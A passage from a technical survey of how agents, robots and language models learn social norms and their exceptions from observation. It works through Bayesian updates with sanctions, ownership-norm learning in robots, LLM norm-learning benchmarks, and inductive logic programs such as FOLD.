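Several of these norms can hold at once, and differently worded norms can have the same effect. If every path from *a* to *d* goes through either *b* or *c*, then banning the step from *a* to *b* amounts to requiring the step from *a* to *c*. The candidates are therefore not rivals for a total probability of one. The learner instead compares each of them separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms:

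new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms).

An observation consists of a path and a record of any sanctions along it. The learner works out one likelihood ratio for the sanctions and another for the path, and multiplies the odds by both.

Sanctions were already the main evidence in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010). In its virtual restaurant, a waiter may yell at a customer who leaves without tipping. The learner recognises yelling as a sanction before it knows the cause. It then searches the preceding events for that cause using association rule mining, a technique for finding events that regularly occur together. Obligations are harder to find this way than prohibitions, because the cause is something that did not happen. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a companion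 method that looks for the forbidden act. Both methods rely on sanctions, so they have little evidence to learn from when everyone follows the norm.

Cranefield and colleagues allow for missing or misplaced sanctions. Observers may fail to notice a violation, or notice it and let it pass. People also punish each other out of malice or for offending their personal values, rather than for violating a norm. If *p* is the chance of such a punishment at any step, *o* the chance that someone observes a violation and *s* the chance that an observer sanctions it, then a sanction follows a violation with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*os*. The experiments set *p* to 0.01 and both *o* and *s* to 0.99.

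| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| The step does not violate it | 0.010 | 0.990 |

If there are no norms, every step belongs in the bottom row. A sanction straight after a suspected violation therefore favours the norm by 98 to 1, and the lack of one counts against it by about 50 to 1.

For the path, the learner needs a model of how agents choose. With a probability equal to the compliance rate *c*, an agent discards every plan that would violate the norm and picks at random from what is left. Otherwise it picks at random from all its plans, and may comply by accident:

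P(path | norm) = *c* × (share of compliant plans that match the path) + (1 − *c*) × (share of all plans that match it).

### Three trips past the ward sister

Suppose the porters' two routes are equally attractive and the compliance rate is 76%. The other 24% of trips split evenly between the routes, which gives the 12% entry rate used earlier. If there is no norm, each route has a probability of 0.5. The robot watches one trip, starting with odds of 0.5 for "never enter the corridor", the setting Cranefield and colleagues used for every candidate.

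| What the robot sees | Path ratio | Sanction ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The porter stays out and nobody reacts | 0.88 / 0.5 = 1.76 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The porter enters and the sister scolds | 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 | 98 | 11.8 |
| The porter enters and nobody reacts | 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |

It would take six obedient trips to raise the odds that the norm exists as much as one violation that draws a scolding. A learner using this calculation also no longer mistakes an unpopular route for a forbidden one. If the corridor were one of 20 routes, a trip that avoided it would multiply the odds by only 1.04.

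*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) applies the same update and "no norms" baseline to records of international events. Outside a simulation, the compliance rate is unknown, so the learner has to guess it.

### Results after 20 observations

The experiments used a random graph with 35 nodes, and each experiment had 50 repetitions. A later paper by Cranefield and Ashish Dhiman reports that there were 1,932 candidate norms, of which seven were real. Simulated agents chose their paths exactly as the model assumes. The learner ranked the candidates by their odds and obeyed a given number of the top ones, even if some were less likely than no norm.

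Since differently worded norms can be equivalent, Cranefield and colleagues scored the learned norms by the behaviour they allow, not by their wording. Precision is the share of trips the learner would make under the learned norms that comply with the real norms, so low precision means the learned norms are too loose. Recall is the share of trips allowed by the real norms that the learned norms also allow, so low recall means the learned norms are too strict. The table gives both as percentages, precision first. "Data mining" refers to the sanction-based methods of Savarimuthu and colleagues, and "plan recognition" to Oren and Meneguzzi's threshold method.

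| Violation setting | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8 / 95.5 | 45.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67.4 / 85.1 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 56.8 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The violation setting is the share of trips on which the agent ignores the norms, so even at 100% some trips comply by chance. A learner that knows the setting is 100% learns nothing from the paths, because the path ratio is always 1, and has to rely on sanctions. It still reaches 57 and 74, which is impressive, but these agents sanction about 98% of violations, and few hospitals sanction that large a share.

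Cranefield and colleagues blame the rival methods' failure on inferring too many norms. That is consistent with the results for plan recognition, which inferred between 25 and 30 norms on average, against 18 for the Bayesian learner, but not with those for data mining, which averaged between 6 and 17 and whose recall never exceeded 11%. Perhaps the kind of norm matters more than the number, since one mistaken obligation to pass through a particular node rules out every trip that bypasses it. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favoured the Bayesian method, because the real norms came from its own norm language.

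The norms the Bayesian learner infers are mostly too loose. At the 1% setting, recall rose from 43% after one observation to 96% after 20, while precision rose only from 63% to 65%. More evidence mainly removed mistaken restrictions, and about a third of the trips the learner would make still broke a real norm. An agent that ignored norms would have a recall of 100%, and its precision would be the share of random trips that happen to comply. Cranefield and colleagues don't report that share, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% is due to learning.

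In a separate test with 30% violations, sanctions raised precision and lowered recall. The learner may have blamed some unrelated punishments on innocent steps. (The paper's conclusion credits sanctions with improving recall, which is the opposite of what its results section describes.)

### One compliance rate for every occasion

The model uses the same compliance rate for emergencies and ordinary times. In the earlier example of 100 trips, the ward sister might scold the porters after the 2 ordinary entries and say nothing after the 10 emergency ones.

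The paths alone favour a total ban by 1.76⁸⁸ × 0.24¹², or about 150 trillion to one, so a robot that considers only paths puts the emergency entries down to random disobedience and adopts a norm that is too strict. If the robot also counts the sanctions, the two scoldings multiply the odds by about 9,600, but the ten silences divide them by about 10¹⁷. With starting odds of 0.5, the final odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the total ban.

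One more emergency entry without a scolding changes the odds to 30 to 1 against the ban. A robot that follows only norms with odds above 1 would then wrongly drop the ban for ordinary trips too. It cannot learn an exception for emergencies, because none of the six kinds of norm can express one.

One remedy is to learn norms separately for each context. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) attaches to each norm a context and an interval, such as 0.9 to 1 for "be quiet in the library". The centre of the interval shows how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and a wider interval means there is less evidence. A robot with separate intervals for ordinary trips and emergencies would not confuse the two, but it would already need to know that emergencies should be treated as a separate context.

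Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, include exceptions in the language they use to express norms. In their simulation, a robot arm clears coloured blocks from part of a table and puts each one in one of three zones. After a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, but square blocks may always go into zone 3. This permission overrides the zone 2 rule, so putting a square block in zone 3 is a justified exception.

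Their likelihood works like the earlier one, with a compliant robot choosing at random among the permitted zones. For example, a run might have five blocks, with the norm affecting only a square block that comes straight after a red one in zone 1, and the robot might ignore the norm on 10% of runs. If the robot puts the square in zone 3, the run is 14.5 times as probable under the norm with the exception as under the norm without it, because without the exception the robot could only have put it there by ignoring the norm. If the robot puts the square in zone 2, the run is about 1.9 times as probable under the norm without the exception. One use of the exception therefore outweighs four occasions on which the robot could have used it and didn't.

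Longer norms start with a lower probability, so adding an exception makes a norm more probable only if it improves the norm's predictions. There are infinitely many possible norms, and the learner searches them by replacing a random part of its current norm and deciding, partly by chance, whether to keep the change. When the robot ignored the norm on up to 25% of runs, the true norm or an equivalent one was the most probable. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes more probable. Even so, the norm that the search visited most often had a precision of at least 77% and a recall of at least 87% at every rate up to 55%.

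These are the best results so far for telling an exception from disobedience, though they come from a single true norm with three trials at each rate. Cranefield and Dhiman also assume that the learner knows how often the robot ignores the norm. A learner that also had to estimate this rate could explain the same behaviour by assuming more disobedience and fewer exceptions.

### Assuming that everyone shares the norms

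Cranefield and colleagues' agents have no reason to prefer one plan to another. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give their agents interests, and their learner looks for behaviour that goes against those interests. The learner assumes that everyone else knows the same set of norms and tries to follow it. This is a large assumption, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes. It also lets the learner pool evidence from different agents, since, as Tan and Ong point out, members of a society share norms in a way they don't share desires.

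The agents play a game built on Melting Pot, a Google DeepMind simulator. They eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents look like cleaners, some like farmers, and each has a territory. There are 68 candidate norms, among them "don't step onto a cell with an apple on someone else's land" and "if you are a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty". The learner starts by giving each norm a probability of 5% and adopts a norm once that probability reaches 95%.

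To update its belief about a norm, the learner plans for the other agent twice, once assuming the norm holds and once assuming it doesn't. It then compares how probable the observed action is in each case. It assumes an action's probability is proportional to e^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's value to the agent, including later rewards and the penalty for any violation.

Suppose an agent beside a neighbour's apple can either eat it, for a reward of 1, or walk on. Ignoring later rewards, it walks on with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, if there is no norm. Under the norm, a penalty of 1 for eating the apple cancels the reward, so the probability is 50%. Each apple left uneaten therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.86, and ten in a row raise the probability that the norm exists from 5% to 96%. Each apple eaten multiplies the odds by 0.68, so seeing one apple left and one eaten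 still makes the norm more likely.

In the main experiment, a learner spent 300 steps watching three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated this 13 times, and the learner picked up 83% of the norms on average. Earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

The learner had the most trouble with the norm that farmers must pay their cleaners. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was still only 0.4. To pay, a farmer has to run after the cleaner with apples, and often fails to do so in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the learner often mistook a norm that was hard to satisfy for one that did not exist, which makes its rules too loose. They suggest a better learner would distinguish failing to comply from having no duty to comply, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's action-based score did in the tiny SlimChance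 world.

Agents that are unsure of a norm can also cause the whole group to lose it. In another experiment, old agents died and were replaced by newcomers who had to learn the norms. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Every ten steps, each agent randomly chose which norms to follow, according to its beliefs, and it sometimes dropped an obligation halfway through. The others then had less evidence that the obligation existed, even though the agent had only been unsure.

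### Explaining away

The learner also adopted many norms that the experienced agents did not hold. After 300 steps, only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real when there were five real norms, and only 6% were when there was one. By these averages, it had adopted roughly ten false norms in either case.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also call these percentages precision and recall, but they count norms, while Cranefield and colleagues count trips. This reverses what low scores mean. A false norm adds a restriction, so low precision tends to mean that the inferred norms are too strict, and a missing norm leaves one out, so low recall means that they are too loose.

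Some of the false norms came from the environment. The learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because it never saw anyone do so. But the cleaners kept the river from ever getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

Others came from a mathematical shortcut. Sixty-eight norms can form 2⁶⁸ sets, far too many to check, so the learner updates its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one. This prevents explaining away, in which accepting one explanation for an observation removes the need for another.

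A learner that updates its belief in each norm separately can become too confident in all of them. Suppose two norms, A and B, each have a prior probability of 5%, and the learner sees behaviour that is almost impossible unless at least one of them holds. If it updates them separately, both beliefs climb towards 100%. If it considers them together, there are four cases, with prior probabilities of 90.25% for neither norm, 4.75% for A alone, 4.75% for B alone and 0.25% for both. The behaviour nearly rules out the first case. After rescaling, A alone and B alone each have a probability of about 49%, and both together have under 3%. The learner should believe that one of the norms holds without knowing which.

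Some of these extra norms are harmless. The candidates include duties to clean once dirt reaches 30%, 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%, and a cleaner who follows the 30% norm also follows the others. Six of the apparent errors could therefore be consequences of one real norm. Cranefield and colleagues scored behaviour, which would have counted these six as harmless, although their learner also considers one norm at a time.

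Applying the same shortcut to exceptions would make rules too loose. In the earlier ten-trip example, five circumstances were present on the porters' single emergency entry. If the same five kept occurring together, a robot that judged each one separately would eventually accept all five as exceptions, even though one was enough to explain the entries.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps the idea of shared norms and adds a check on whether they work. After the usual update, the learner multiplies its belief in each norm by a factor based on the norm's observed efficacy, then rescales the results. This should weed out some accidental norms, but a norm can exist without being useful, so the learner may also stop believing in real norms that serve no purpose, such as some dress codes, and get into trouble for breaking them.

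### Language models as newcomers

Two 2026 studies put language models in the newcomer's place and used arbitrary norms so that the models could not rely on what they already knew about good manners.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a grid world, such as a café or a shop, with several scripted agents and one of 50 hidden norms. Each violation is immediately marked with a red cross that everyone can see. The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. On the layout it had learned in, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the norm.

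The models learned most from sanctions on their own violations, less from sanctions on others, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished and kept the belief until it received a sanction itself. In a world where every violation draws a sanction, the first unpunished move should have been enough to reject the belief. Oren and Meneguzzi's strict rule, which rejects a candidate norm after one contrary case, would have been the right one here if it counted only unpunished moves.

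In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found learned rules that were too strict for another reason. A newcomer model joins a debate between two other models, which ignore any message that breaks a hidden norm, such as a requirement to include a certain symbol. Some of the debaters also have personal habits that nobody enforces. An editor model studies past debates and edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The editor models copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the editor's written description listed that symbol, another symbol and two unrelated words as requirements.

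Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the debaters habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Most of the editors still copied these habits, and the newcomers then did worse both at following the norm and at answering the question.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar test. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit as well. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. Two differences between the tests could explain this. Li and colleagues chose norms that the model already handled perfectly, and a red cross marks a particular move, whereas silence in a debate applies to a whole message and doesn't show what was wrong with it. A newcomer could find out what was wrong by leaving out one habit at a time and seeing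 whether the others still reply. Wynn and colleagues suggest designing future systems around that kind of question, although each trial could be met with silence again.

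## A robot that revises its facts before its rules

Most of the learners described so far knew the situation and had to work out the rule. A robot in a shared office has to work out part of the situation too, because it can see a mug but not whose it is. If someone stops it from throwing the mug away, the robot may have the wrong rule, or it may have the right rule but be wrong about who owns the mug.

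In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a system that can reach either conclusion and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. They start with a remark that a cleaning robot might hear about a mug: "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark contains a fact (the mug belongs to Casey), an instruction (leave this mug alone) and a norm (leave it alone because it is Casey's). The system records each separately.

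### Norms, permissions and owners

Each norm forbids an action under certain conditions, and the robot may do anything the norms don't forbid. In the system's notation, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means the robot must not throw away an object that someone owns. Conditions can also include things the robot can see, such as an object's colour or the area it is in.

Object-specific permissions allow or forbid a single action on a single object. The robot learns norms from them and also uses them to store exceptions. In one example, the robot is allowed to handle everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil. Because it checks these permissions before it acts, it can leave the pencil alone without a rule that explains why.

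The system stores the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, since people share things. Unless someone has claimed an object, the robot guesses who owns it from its position, its colour and when each person last touched it. A rule applied to an uncertain fact gives an uncertain answer. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, then it is 75% sure that it must not throw the wallet away. It leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold the user has chosen.

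Suppose Blake now lets the robot throw away an old red cup of Blake's. The rule forbids this, so the learner tries to narrow it. The learner adds conditions to form a sub-rule that covers the cup but as few as possible of the objects the robot must keep, then subtracts that sub-rule from the original. Say the robot has instructions to keep two of Blake's other things and four of Alexis's, none of them red. The sub-rule "owned by Blake" would cover two protected objects, while "owned by anyone and red" would cover none. The learner subtracts the second, and the rule now protects only belongings that are not red.

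This is a broad conclusion to draw from one cup. If Blake's reason was that the cup had cracked, the new rule is too loose and could leave Alexis's red scarf unprotected. The learner is more careful when it has more evidence. If every sub-rule covers too many protected objects, it leaves the rule unchanged and keeps the exception only as a permission for that cup.

The learner treats rules that people state directly in a similar way. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, so the learner narrows a stated rule to fit the permissions it already has. It doesn't widen the rule, because a person who meant everybody's stuff would have said so. Tan and colleagues take both assumptions from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

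### Inferring an owner from a reprimand

The robot knows the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any" and is about to throw away a green bottle. It gives Alexis a 10% chance of owning the bottle, and Blake and Casey 5% each. If these chances are independent, the probability that anyone owns it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.188. Then someone tells the robot not to throw the bottle away. By Bayes' rule,

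P(Alexis owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Alexis owns it) × P(Alexis owns it) / P(forbidden).

The robot finds the two probabilities of "forbidden" by applying its own rules to the bottle, first assuming that Alexis owns it and then using its current guesses about who does. The first probability is 1 and the second is 0.188, so the probability that Alexis owns the bottle rises to 0.10/0.188, or about 53%. The probabilities for Blake and Casey rise to 27% each. The robot is now certain that someone owns the bottle, but not who.

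The robot would have become just as certain from a starting point of 1%, because its only rule against throwing things away is about ownership. If it already knows that it must not throw away anything green, that rule explains the reprimand, and the ownership probabilities don't change. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner lacked this explaining away.

The calculation assumes that the instructor is never wrong. If 5% of instructions were wrong, perhaps because the speaker misjudged which bottle the robot was reaching for, the probability that someone owns the bottle would rise only to 81%. For an object whose probability of being owned started at 1%, it would rise to 16%, and the robot should then suspect that the instruction was a mistake.

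### The 10% switch

The reprimand could also mean that the office has a rule the robot hasn't learned, such as a ban on binning anything green because green bottles go to recycling. Tan and colleagues would have liked to set a prior distribution over rules and infer rules and owners jointly, but they had no principled way to choose the prior. Instead, their robot learns new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with what its rules predict. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

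Suppose the robot had used joint inference, with a prior probability of 1% for the recycling rule. After one reprimand, a hidden owner would be the better explanation, with a probability of 0.188 against 0.01 for the rule. If people then protected a second and a third green bottle, each with the same chance of having an owner, the ownership explanation would require every bottle to have one, so its probability would fall to 0.035 and then to 0.0066. The recycling rule would explain all three bottles, and its probability would stay at 0.01. The robot would therefore adopt the rule at the third bottle, or at the fifth if its prior were 0.1%, but it has no basis for choosing the prior.

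The switch depends on the share of conflicts, not on how well either explanation fits them. Suppose a robot has received 50 permissions, all fitting its rules, when the office introduces the recycling rule. Five reprimands about green bottles make 5 conflicts in 55, or 9.1%, so the robot keeps its rules and decides that each bottle has an owner. Its rules are now too loose, and it will throw away the next green bottle it finds. A sixth reprimand raises the share to 10.7%, which is past the limit. After 500 permissions it would need 56 reprimands, so the robot gets slower to learn new rules as it gains experience.

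This assumes that the count uses the robot's original ownership estimates, which Tan and colleagues don't specify. If it used the revised ones, each conflict would disappear as soon as the robot explained it, and the robot might never learn the rule.

A new robot makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it has received four permissions that fit its rules, and then someone stops it from throwing away a blue mug. The mug is Casey's, but the robot took it for unowned because it was at the far end of the table from Casey's other things. One conflict in five is 20%, so the robot looks for a new rule. If nobody has yet let it throw away anything blue, "forbid trash if isColored blue" fits perfectly. That rule is too strict. The robot will now leave blue litter where it is, when it only had to learn that the mug was Casey's. A single conflict among the first nine permissions always exceeds 10%, so a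 new robot revises its rules before its facts.

Tan and colleagues did take a precaution against errors building up. The robot uses owners inferred from rules to answer users' questions about who owns something, but not to learn new rules or train its perceptual guesses. When the sixth reprimand triggers rule learning, the robot therefore works from six green bottles that probably have no owner, which are the examples it needs to find the recycling rule.

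### Twenty blocks and three people

The simulations used 20 coloured blocks. Three simulated people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. Each person's blocks lay close together, and owners touched their own blocks about every 10 seconds, while others touched them about every 1,000 seconds. Colour was random. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away anything that someone owns, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. All results are averages over 100 trials.

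The first test measured how accurately the learned rules predicted what the robot was allowed to do.

| Robot's knowledge of owners | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| 40% to 80% certain | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |

A baseline robot that assumes it may do anything scores 0.583, because it is right 25% of the time about throwing away and 75% of the time about each of picking up and collecting. A robot that forbids all throwing away and allows everything else would be a tougher comparison. It would score 0.75 without learning any conditions, so the learner's 0.761 is only a slight improvement. The learner does better than this robot would on F1, a measure of how well it identifies forbidden actions (0.519 against about 0.29). When the learner had definite ownership information and permissions for at least half the blocks,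 its rules meant roughly the same as the real ones. With less information, they often meant something quite different.

The second test could not show whether inferring owners from rules helps, because the robot already knew the owner of every block that came with a permission. It learned the true owners and the permissions for half the blocks, then had to guess the owners of the rest. It was right 90.4% of the time without the inference and 89.7% with it. Tan and colleagues mention another version, in which the robot was given permissions but no owners and inferred the owners correctly. They give no figures, on the grounds that the result follows from Bayes' rule. That is reasonable when the rules are right, but none of the tests isolates a reprimand that leaves both rules and owners in doubt, or uses a limit other than 10%.

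In the last test, the robot started with no norms and had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to. The simulation corrected each mistake, including wrongly leaving a block alone, and named the owner where it mattered. The robot made 6.30 mistakes when collecting and 6.32 when throwing away, while the baseline made 8.75 and 15. The baseline for throwing away is easy to beat, because a robot that never threw anything away would make only 5 mistakes, one for each unowned block. But the robot in the test had to learn what was forbidden during the task, and its final rules had an accuracy of 0.975 for collecting and 0.877 for throwing away.

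When the robot received no correction, it stored its own prediction as a confirmed example. This works in a simulation that corrects every error. In an office where people often aren't watching, the robot would learn that its unnoticed mistakes were allowed.

Because the robot revises facts readily, it also has no defence against someone who lies about a fact to get round a rule. In a video of the real robot, it hears "No Baxter, that's mine!" and then refuses a second person's order to throw the object away. When the second person claims to be the sole owner, the robot obeys.

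### Joint inference since 2019

Later systems supply parts of the joint inference that Tan and colleagues wanted, though none of those below infers norms and ownership together.

The system closest in method learns arithmetic. In *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, Dai and Muggleton (2020) gave it images of handwritten digits and a final result, and it had to work out both the digits and the program that produced the result. It scores each combination of digits and program by multiplying the probability of the digits, given the images, by a prior for the program, 6/(π*c*)², where *c* is a measure of complexity such as the program's length. This lets the system compare the possibility of a misread digit with that of a wrong program on the same scale.

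In the green bottle example, this prior would lead the robot to adopt the recycling rule too soon, after a single reprimand. Adding the rule doubles the length of the rule set, which cuts its prior to a quarter, and 0.25 is already more than the 0.188 chance that the bottle has an owner. The prior does not account for how many other colours and areas could have explained the reprimand, whereas the porters' robot divided its belief among 50 circumstances.

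*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior over rules but treats the facts as fixed. Its simulated robot learns where it may put things from yes-or-no verdicts, starting with about 1,800 possible rules and allowing for 5% of verdicts being wrong. If it misperceives the scene, it can only attribute the error to a rule or the verdict. Replacing perceived facts with true ones raised the score of a version without memory from 0.551 to 0.682, while a robot that knew the true rule scored 0.861. In the full system, a remembered verdict on a nearly identical situation overrides the rules, much like an object-specific permission. This helped when situations recurred, but after an unannounced rule change the robot kept using outdated verdicts.

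Two later papers co-written by the ownership study's first author also deal with priors. Tan and Ong inferred norms jointly with people's desires, and asked participants for the priors. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's paper, agents can see their whole environment, so they have no hidden facts to infer. The paper suggests that language models could supply priors over norms.

People seem to weigh such explanations together. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) told 358 participants about invented acts, such as "daxing", and an authority who might punish people for doing them. Participants who were unsure whether an act was wrong took punishment as a sign that it was. The effect was only a little over half as strong if they had read that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed the act was harmless mostly kept that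 belief and concluded that the authority was biased. Which belief participants revised depended on how confident they were in each, and a count of past conflicts cannot capture that dependence.

Two recent robot systems infer who owns what but do not learn what ownership forbids. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) infers owners from long-term observation of who uses what, and *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also uses household roles and asks users questions. Hashimoto and colleagues' robot identified the exact set of owners with an accuracy of 0.988 in a simulated home. In one failure, it assigned Tom's cup to Mary because its guesses about related objects had reinforced the error. Tan and colleagues had kept inferred owners out of their robot's training data to prevent this kind of feedback.

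Another way to revise facts before rules is to check the facts again. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a model that describes images with a program that searches for logical rules. When no rule fits all the examples, the system uses the image model to check each fact separately and replaces any that fail the check. It changes the set of rules under consideration only if this doesn't work. Facts therefore change because of new evidence about them, not just because a rule requires it. In the green bottle example, the robot would ask whose bottle it is before concluding that it must belong to someone.

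## Rule learners that separate exceptions from noise

A learner with correct facts must still decide which violations should be written into the rule as exceptions. Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which the learner receives positive examples, negative examples and background facts, and looks for logical rules that imply the positive examples but not the negative ones. FOLD and ILASP3 are learners of this kind, and a newer learner, ARIA, does a similar job with graphs. All three can include exceptions in a rule, but they need very different amounts of evidence to do so.

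### Birds fly, unless they are abnormal

The standard example of a default rule is that birds fly. As a line in a logic program, it reads

fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab(X)

or "X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot prove that X is abnormal". This kind of "not" is known as negation as failure, because it holds whenever a proof is missing. The program therefore assumes that a bird it knows nothing else about can fly. A second rule, ab(X) ← penguin(X), supplies an exception, and if the program then learns that the bird is a penguin, it withdraws its conclusion. A collection of rules like these is a default theory.

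In *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017) introduced FOLD because most earlier systems treated exceptions and noise the same way. They also wanted better rules than those produced by an older algorithm, FOIL. From a few examples of animals, FOIL learned that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin, which fits the examples but also implies that a table flies. FOLD avoids this by allowing only positive conditions in the general part of a rule.

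Their data set has two birds that fly, Tweety and Et, and two animals that don't, a cat called Kitty and a penguin called Polly. FOLD works through it as follows:

1. **Learn a general rule.** FOLD starts from "everything flies", which is right for two of the four animals, and scores each condition it could add. The score is *t* × (log₂ of the new share − log₂ of the old share), where the share is the proportion of covered animals that fly and *t* is the number of flyers still covered. Adding "bird" removes Kitty and raises the share from 1/2 to 2/3, for a score of about 0.83. "Cat" and "penguin" cover no flyers at all.
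2. **Collect the counterexamples.** Penguins are birds, so the rule still covers Polly. No further positive condition improves it.
3. **Swap the examples.** Polly becomes the positive example, Tweety and Et become the negative ones, and FOLD runs itself again.
4. **Look for a rule among the counterexamples.** "Penguin" covers Polly and neither of the others, so FOLD adds ab(X) ← penguin(X).

The 2017 walk-through leaves Tweety and Et out of the run in which positive and negative examples are swapped, which would leave no negative examples to constrain the exception. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) includes them.

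Because FOLD calls itself, an exception can have exceptions of its own. On a data set of mushrooms, it learned that narrow gills indicate poison unless they are crowded, but that narrow, crowded gills still indicate poison if the stalk has an enlarging shape.

The idea behind the swap comes from Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain, who argued that exceptions may have a pattern while noise has none. FOLD lists by name any example it can't otherwise describe. When Shakerin and colleagues added a jet that flies, without any other facts about it, FOLD produced an extra rule saying that X flies if X is on the list [jet]. They call the jet noisy data, but the label doesn't quite fit, because jets do fly and the program only lacked a predicate for aircraft.

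### The ambulance and the distracted driver

Suppose a learner watches ten vehicles approach traffic lights. Four stop at a red light. Two ambulances with sirens on drive through a red light, and so does Dan, who is distracted. The other three drive through a green light. The learner's task is to find a rule for when vehicles stop, and it can describe each case only with the words "red" and "siren".

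FOLD first adds "red", which raises the share of vehicles that stop from 4/10 to 4/7. The two ambulances and Dan remain as counterexamples. After the swap, "siren" covers both ambulances and none of the vehicles that stopped, so it becomes an exception. Nothing separates Dan from the drivers who stopped, so FOLD lists him:

- stops(X) ← red(X), not ab(X)
- ab(X) ← siren(X)
- ab(X) ← X is on the list [Dan]

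The learner should make a reusable exception for the ambulances and conclude that Dan's entry excuses nobody else. *DeFAb* (2026), a set of reasoning tasks about exceptions, describes the same choice for penguins. Exempting a single penguin leaves the theory wrong about the next one, while exempting every bird loses good predictions.

However, this result depends on the ambulances being among the examples. If Dan is the only driver to run a red light, FOLD finds no pattern among the counterexamples. Under the algorithm in the 2017 paper, it then drops the general rule and lists the four vehicles that stopped. It can't keep "stop at red" because that rule covers Dan, a negative example, and the paper proves that FOLD's rules always cover every positive example and no negative one. One careless driver is therefore enough to replace a sound rule with a list that doesn't apply to the next driver.

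### How little a pattern needs

A pattern can also rest on a single example, as it did with Polly, the only penguin. In another test, Shakerin and colleagues used a numerical version called FOLD-R on 14 days of weather data to learn when people play tennis. It learned that they play when the temperature is at most 75, except on rainy, windy days and on sunny days with humidity of at least 95. Only one day in the data matches the second exception. People may dislike playing in humid sunshine, or someone may have been ill that day.

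Unlike the porters' robot, FOLD doesn't adjust for how many circumstances could have supplied the exception. Suppose the traffic records include 50 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each driver, such as whether the car has a roof rack, and each is true of half of all drivers. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of these facts is true of Dan and of none of the four drivers who stopped, so FOLD would probably learn a spurious exception, such as that cars with roof racks may run red lights. If a hundred drivers had stopped, a single fact would hardly ever distinguish Dan from all of them, but FOLD could keep adding conditions until they described only Dan.

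Later versions are designed to control this. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) limits the length of a rule and uses description length, a measure of how compactly the rules summarise the data, to identify noise. Wang and Gupta's FOLD-R++ adds an exception ratio. The learner stops refining a general rule and looks for exceptions once the remaining counterexamples are at most a set fraction of the examples the rule gets right. It also stops once a new clause would cover none of the remaining examples, so it would leave Dan as an error instead of listing him.

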